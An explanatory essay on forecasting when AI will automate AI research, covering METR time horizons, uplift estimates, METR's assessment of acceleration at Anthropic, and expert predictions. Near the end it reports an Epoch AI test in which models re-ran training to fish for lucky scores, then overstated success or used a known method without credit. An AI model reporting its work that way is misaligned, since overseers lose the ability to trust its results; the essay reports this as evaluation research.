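This helps only if some finite horizon is enough, and Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear whether any is. An AI might complete almost any year-long task that someone can specify, and a company might still need programmers to decide what to build.

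Cotra suggests that the required task length could instead be quite short. Debugging one fault is hard to split between people, but a team can divide a year-long software project into pieces. If all long projects could be divided this way, AIs that reliably did 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some of them managing the others. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

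The trend may also change. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's data about equally well, but the curves give very different forecasts. METR uses an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because growth has shown no sign of slowing.

Even steady exponential growth in time horizons may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth may have been easy for this reason. But that cannot explain the recent speed, because the rise from o3's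 110 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours was all above half an hour, and it took ten months, or 3.7 months per doubling. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI has the same problem, because none has equal units like a thermometer's degrees.

### Measuring uplift instead

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added a method with a clearer threshold. It uses uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's work, in this case programming at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so their simple model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x when the AC arrives. Then

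(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19, log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months = 21 months,

which gives May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives these dates:

| Change | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| AC needs 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 44 | Spring 2030 |

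The threshold now matters little, because raising it from 20x to the 32x implied by the group's full model adds less than four months. The present uplift matters much more, because uplift minus 1 is 25 times larger at 2x than at 1.04x.

Estimates of the current uplift from AI conflict, even though something that exists today should be easier to measure. The 1.04x is the low end of the range a METR study found, which ran up to 1.2x. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. The 4x comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

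The estimate of the doubling time is even less reliable. An earlier survey at Anthropic gave an uplift of 1.25x, so uplift minus 1 apparently grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was unusually far ahead of the trend. But the first survey's figure was a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's programming tool, and the second survey's was a geometric mean, so part of the growth may come from differences in who was surveyed and how their answers were summarized.

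Experiments could improve on surveys. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The pilot covered a single task and compared two AIs with each other, so it didn't measure the uplift over working without AI.

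One reader of the August forecast objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that an AI can work without people. Suppose an AI does 95% of a job instantly and a programmer does the other 5% by hand. The programmer now works 20 times as fast, which is Kokotajlo's figure for the AC, but the company still needs programmers. The full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, including the last 5%. That is plausible, but the uplift trend doesn't show when it will happen.

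### Three methods, one answer

The AI Futures Project also forecasts from the revenue of the leading AI company. It relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one score. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the best ECI score, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, and guessed what the leading company's revenue would be when it had just built an AC. At sixfold growth a year, a guess ten times too low would make the forecast date about 15 months too early. Revenue is easy to count, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

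Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the answers. Still, the three methods are far from independent. They share a model of how AI progresses, so if data center construction stalled, all three would give dates that were too early. One person also chose all three thresholds, already having a general sense of when the AC was likely to arrive. The group acknowledges that its members may have favored numbers that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs for it.

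The forecasters' estimates differed more than the estimates from Kokotajlo's methods did. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's overall medians for the AC were about two years apart, and Brendan Halstead's median, January 2029, was between them. Halstead also thought the model was too confident, and lowered its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%. A better test would have three people choose their thresholds separately, each for a different method.

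### Whether progress has sped up

The estimated doubling time depends on which years a forecaster uses. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of progress by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checking how well each predicted the later data. Three measures, the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Usually, the best fit used one line for ordinary models and another for the reasoning models introduced in 2024. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump and progressed two to three times as fast as ordinary models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a further speed-up at Anthropic.

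Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies have done little training for such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change would have been hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can use those checks for training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

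Extending the 2023 trend to 2026 would have underestimated progress, because reasoning models made the trend steeper. Another new method could do so again. But if progress sped up because companies rapidly increased spending on the new kind of training behind these models, progress may slow once that spending is a large share of their budgets.

Other tests also show exponential growth. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a doubling time of about five months, using an AI's estimates of how long people would take. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) finds similar trends in areas including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though with noisier data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that these tests share METR's faults, because many rely on guesses about human times, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train their models to do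 well on all of them.

### Whose hours?

The human times are uncertain even in METR's own test. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for this, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. That is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the November rate. It would be more serious if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because that could change the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

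It matters more that the people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues tested some fixes from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AIs' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor 40 hours might then take a company's own programmer between two and eight. Since an AC has to replace the company's own programmers, this difference could delay its arrival by 8 to 15 months at the November rate.

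People also fail at long tasks, so holding AI to a fixed success rate may be unfair. Of the 558 human attempts at METR's longer tasks, 286 succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead compares AI success rates with people's, and estimates that AI will match people at tasks of every length around 2026 or 2027. METR gives the human success rates little weight because it thinks its participants had too little incentive to finish the long tasks.

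### The gap between tests and work

By late 2026 forecasters could compare METR's test with records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that November, examines how the company's researchers use AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours, whereas the horizon on METR's test was a working week.

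*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the comparison at 80% success, using OpenAI's data and figures Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. For the same models, horizons estimated from test scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam estimated a test horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes).

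Naam inferred the 26.7-hour figure from ECI scores; METR did not measure it. It is more than three times the eight hours assumed for Astra above, though eight hours would still be 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Starting from 12 minutes instead of eight hours moves the projected date for a one-year horizon from early 2029 to autumn 2030, or from spring 2031 to mid-2034 at the slower rate.

These dates depend on horizons at real work growing as fast as horizons on the test. Naam thinks they do not, because OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Kwa and colleagues had found earlier that AI did worse on messier tasks but improved at them just as quickly. But their messy tasks were still scored automatically, and Naam's comparison covers only a few months.

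Naam's critics replied that the ECI may be a poor basis for the estimate and that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead. They also pointed out that some of the tasks researchers give to AI may be impossible, for example because the idea behind an experiment is wrong. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, an AI could reach 80% success only by completing all the others, so its 80% horizon would be tiny even if the AI were better than any person. To reach 50%, it would need to complete only 62.5% of the possible tasks. This would help explain why the gap is smaller, about thirteenfold, at 50% success. OpenAI could test the explanation by giving a sample of the same tasks to its researchers.

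*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the organization expects of its employees. It is less likely here that the models fell short because the tasks were impossible.

How well a task is specified also matters. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. But Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the agents' successful runs of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A programmer who steps in once to correct a misunderstanding may still save most of a day. That saving counts as uplift, but an AC would have had to notice the mistake itself.

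For AGI, the gap could be larger than for the AC, since most occupations have fewer tasks that a computer can check. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If an AI's horizon in some profession were a thousandth of its horizon in programming, it would need ten more doublings to catch up. That would take three years at the November rate and almost six at the rate METR first reported.

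## When AI speeds up AI research

If AI does part of the research that improves AI, a trend measured before this began can badly understate later progress. Each improvement helps researchers make the next one sooner. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. The date of AGI depends on which of these effects is stronger, and by how much.

Suppose AGI is ten or twenty equal steps away, and the next step takes a year.

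| Each step takes | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the one before | 15.9 years | 57.3 years |
| The same time | 10 years | 20 years |
| 10% less time | 6.5 years | 8.8 years |
| 20% less time | 4.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 30% less time | 3.2 years | 3.3 years |

A forecaster who has seen only a couple of steps toward AGI can hardly tell whether each step is taking 10% more or 10% less time than the one before. If the first step takes a year, that difference adds up to more than nine years over ten steps. When the steps shorten quickly, the number left has little effect on when AGI arrives. If each step takes 20% less time than the one before, even a thousand steps would take only five years.

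According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, experts disagree wildly about how strongly AI progress will speed up further AI progress. Some expect AIs to find algorithms for smarter AIs, which will find still better algorithms, until several years of progress happen in one. Others expect some speed-up but think harder problems or a shortage of computing power will keep it from compounding.

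Growth can also appear to accelerate when companies growing at different rates are counted together. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic came to make up more of the total. Looking inside a single company can help show whether AI is speeding up research.

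### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

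METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence METR could publish came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

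Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' are. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

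The estimate also depends on models that the public had not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone fit a different account, in which Anthropic's scores jumped once, with its Mythos model, and then rose at the old rate. The unreleased models make that account hard to sustain. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process of AI building better AI.)

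METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

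Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. But METR also wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

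In August, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version of its report, the company gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

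### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

A company whose models improve twice as fast must have sped up its researchers to much more than double their previous speed. Cotra (2026) worked out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

She began with effective compute. If training computation kept growing at its old rate, better algorithms must account for all the extra progress. Suppose they used to supply half of the growth in effective compute. Doubling the total then requires

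0.5 + 0.5 × a = 2, so a = 3,

where a is the factor by which algorithmic progress sped up. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the growth, a is 2.5. Cotra thought 2.5 to 3 reasonable, and widened the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it were uncertain.

Researchers have a poor understanding of how much AI progress comes from better algorithms and how much from more computation. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress almost tenfold.

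Her next step was from algorithms to labor. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumed that labor and experiment compute matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labor has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labor. Squaring also magnifies any error in METR's estimate. The table assumes that algorithms used to account for half of all progress and that AI caused the whole acceleration.

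| Overall speed-up | Algorithmic speed-up | Labor required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.4x, METR's figure with all developers | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x |

Cotra then allowed for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose, leaving computing power aside, that researchers needed a workforce 50% larger each year to maintain the old pace. At twice that pace, they would use up the easy ideas twice as fast and need 125% more labor each year. Hiring would still add only 50%, so AI would have to make each person another 50% more productive every year to maintain the new pace. Since the acceleration had already lasted for months, Cotra put the uplift in October 2026 at perhaps ten times, though she called this very uncertain.

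A tenfold uplift, as Cotra uses the term, is like giving each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day. This is more than having ten times as many staff, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Anthropic's staff had informally reported an uplift of about twelve times, which Cotra found surprisingly close to her own figure.

Cotra also compared METR's findings with Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it might meet this threshold very soon, but she thought it already had.

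### How the forecasts moved to 2027

METR's assessment appeared on 5 November, and the AI Futures Project changed its forecast within five days. All of its forecasters now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had put his median for the SAR at the end of 2028. The forecasters also gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

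They were reacting mainly to the size of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about what you get by crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9. The group's August model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. The speed-up also came about five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very rapid progress.

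The group then estimated the SAR's date in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that reach a 1.7x speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent gains in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
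| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming software progress can feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

February 2027 is the most fragile of these dates. A forecaster can run a model thousands of times with different inputs, then discard every run that disagrees with what has since happened. But when fewer than 4% of the runs remain, those runs may have unusual inputs that happened to produce the right number. This method also treats 1.7x as exact, although METR's range was wide. When the group also required a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, the SAR arrived later because the remaining runs grew more slowly.

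The model gave this result a very low probability, which is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors. Several of the other methods don't use the August model but do use Anthropic's figures, so a mistake in those figures would affect all of these methods. Most of the simple extrapolations also leave out any further speed-up from automation, which could make their dates too late.

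Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised and changed his view only slightly. He notes that six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

### Automated research and runaway progress

Even if AI takes over AI research, progress may not keep accelerating indefinitely. Davidson (2026) treats these as separate questions in *Updates from METR report*. He had left visible progress out of his 2021 prior, but he now saw strong evidence that full automation of AI research was near, because AI was better at research and improving faster than he had realized. He saw only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

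He divided the loop into three stages. Better models supply more research labor, more labor raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The loop can fail at one stage even if another is strong.

Progress can slow down even when AI does most of the research. Suppose, for example, that one step of progress gives a company eight times as much research labor. If experiment compute stays fixed, Cotra's square-root rule implies that total effort rises 2.8-fold. If the next step needs twice as much effort as the last, it takes about 30% less time, and progress accelerates. If it needs four times as much, it takes about 40% longer. If experiments matter more than Cotra assumed, and eight times the labor raises effort only 1.7-fold, even a step that needs twice the effort takes almost 20% longer.

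Davidson became much more confident that better models lead to more labor, because a moderate rise in ECI scores had recently brought a large rise in useful research work. He changed his mind less about whether more labor raises total effort. If scarce computing power strictly limited research, extra labor should have made little difference, but progress had roughly doubled. This counts against the strongest form of the bottleneck view, which he had seen economists defend. It doesn't rule out a later computing bottleneck, which he had always thought more likely than an immediate one.

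Some algorithms also prove useful only in very large training runs. If much progress comes from these, researchers can't speed it up just by having more ideas, because they also need bigger runs. Epoch AI thinks a handful of such methods may explain much of the measured gain in efficiency, and that better training data may explain much of the rest.

Davidson became slightly more confident that more effort produces better models, because some of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning, where progress had been easier than before. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI supplied the labor should become more confident of this than Davidson did, since something else must have caused the speedup.

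Davidson concluded that the loop "still could go either way" and was less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress would keep accelerating. But even if it didn't, he expected full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, so that ten years of progress would take between three and five years.

### Who supplied the extra research

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration but did not rule out experiment compute. Companies use training compute to produce the final model, and experiment compute to try out ideas beforehand. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to give them compute for more experiments, and Tadepalli thinks it would be "crazy"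 if Anthropic had not done so.

In Greenblatt's model of research, labor has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45. Doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, and overall progress by a factor of 1.24. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Anthropic increases experiment compute by the same factor by which AI multiplies labor, so labor accounts for 55% of their combined effect. If that combined effect is the 80% of the acceleration that METR credited to AI, AI's own share is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.

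The same change reduces Cotra's estimate. If labor and experiment compute grow by the same factor, algorithmic progress speeds up by that factor too. Labor then needs to grow only two- to threefold, instead of four- to ninefold.

It also weakens Davidson's argument about bottlenecks. He reasoned that labor had accelerated while growth in computing power had not. If Anthropic also ran far more experiments than its trend implied, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what labor can do alone.

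One answer to Tadepalli is that AI still deserves the credit if Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive. That may be true of the past, but it matters less for the future, because a better model can supply more labor immediately, while extra experiments need new chips or chips diverted from training and customers. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck suggests that the supply of chips will not become a limit within a year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Tadepalli inferred the growth in experiment compute from the company's incentives, and Anthropic could settle the point by publishing how much it grew.

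Tadepalli also finds the reported uplift too large to believe. The twelvefold figure came from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Even the more cautious sevenfold uplift that Tadepalli used earlier would mean, by Greenblatt's model, that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that the company's researchers would agree.

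When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3 times, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. The comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI's researchers may use AI differently from Anthropic's. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

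Other evidence falls between these extremes. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research's Greenblatt defined a fourfold uplift as one where a company would do equally well without AI if its staff could do four hours' work in every hour. In spring 2026, he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not imply an eightfold uplift, but every model he tried gave more than twofold, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before.

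People may also confuse speed with value. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A researcher can spend an hour instead of a day on an analysis that turns out not to be worth doing. Tadepalli says he wrote his review of METR's assessment in eight hours instead of the usual week, but can't do all of his work five times as fast.

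Tadepalli sees further evidence against a powerful feedback loop in Google DeepMind's recovery. If the best internal AI gave its owner a growing advantage, the leaders should have extended their lead. Instead, Google's latest Gemini models narrowed the gap in public tests during 2026, although its reported research automation appeared closer to OpenAI's than to what METR described at Anthropic. He concedes that Anthropic and OpenAI may still be well ahead with unreleased models.

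### From AI research to every other job

Even a strong feedback loop at Anthropic would be direct evidence only about the SAR, not about AGI. Tadepalli argues that the AI Futures Project treats the move from SAR to TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research, the very assumption that people with long timelines dispute. They think progress will depend on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data on work whose results are hard to judge.

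An AI researcher can often learn within hours whether a change to a training program helped, while a lawyer who drafts a contract may not learn for years whether an ambiguous clause will cause a dispute. A SAR could write a million practice contracts overnight, but it could not speed up that feedback. METR's assessment covers well-specified tasks and gives no evidence on how much slow feedback matters.

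The reply is that people become good lawyers by learning from books, colleagues and a few cases, without seeing millions of disputes. Efficient ways of learning must therefore exist, and a SAR should be good at finding them. Companies could also use existing records instead of waiting for new results. But nobody knows how long a SAR would take to find such a method. The group's 35% to 65% probability of TED-AI before 2028 allows for some delay, but a forecaster who thinks real-world data is the main obstacle could accept the group's SAR date and still expect TED-AI many years later.

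### A method the models did not find

A large uplift in research, as in programming, doesn't show that AI could do the work without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that required models to do the whole job.

Epoch AI chose a recent training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. The models in the main test had never seen the paper that introduced it. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each, cut them off from the internet, and asked each to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

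Neither came close. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. But its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this cut the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

Both models nevertheless reported success. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their working notes recorded that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left its repeats out. Exaggerated reporting reduces the value of running many AI researchers at once. A company could start a thousand projects and keep the best, but people would have to check all the write-ups if each were exaggerated.

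The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad experiments. So the models struggled to carry out an idea that someone else had already shown to work, not just to come up with it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to tackle the central questions of unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected the research.

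These tests are small, and Epoch AI's test compares the models with humans who succeeded. Many human teams with the same budget would also have failed to invent an equally good method, though nobody has measured how many. The main test used public models, while METR's estimate included stronger models that Anthropic had not released.

The results are more consistent with a large uplift than with an imminent SAR. Models excellent at engineering could double a company's progress while people still choose the directions and check the results. Owen and Bye think AI is far from automating AI research, but they note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have. For the AI Futures Project's forecast to hold, models must go from achieving 15% of one paper's gain to replacing the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

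## What informed people estimated in late 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people besides the AI Futures Project to move their dates earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Three days later he published *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who had recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his reasons included METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results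 that AI had produced in about a month.

Others gave later dates. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in two to three years. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, gave 2040 as his median for full automation in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The latest median comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which also includes superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events.

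| Who | When | Milestone | Estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 50% by 2047 | Same |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | Four tests, including assembling a model car | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | None |
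| Metaculus | Early December 2026 | Same | April 2030 | None |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | None reported |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Same |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | Automated research packs years of progress into one |
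| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No collective slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | More competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 | No substantial slowdown |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Same | About 20% before 2029 | None reported |
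| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | None reported |

The heads of other AI companies have mostly named years without probabilities. By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, *AI 2027*, 2025). In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which puts his prediction between January 2027 and January 2028. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists predictions of 2029 from Elon Musk and 2028 to 2030 from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who does not run a company. A year given without a probability is hard to compare with the other estimates, because it could be a median, a most likely year or a target.

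Many people who expect AGI much later are difficult to include in the table because they give no date. Yann LeCun argues that a system trained only on text will never reach human-level intelligence, but this doesn't tell us how soon he thinks another kind of system might. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust numerical probabilities for AI events without precedent, which is a reason not to offer one. Tadepalli does not expect superintelligence in 2027, but he could still expect it in 2029 or 2060. According to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), most famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and those who do generally don't update them. The table therefore probably makes opinion look earlier and more uniform than it was.

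### The 2023 survey of researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers avoided this problem by asking everyone for dates, but it took place in October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered each person $50 and described the survey vaguely so that its subject would not affect who replied. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded, a typical rate for very large surveys. Checks for bias found nothing that would change the results much.

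Some respondents were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt the machines.

| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 50% chance in the 2022 survey |
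|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The median date for the second milestone was 69 years later than the median date for the first. It should have been no later, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

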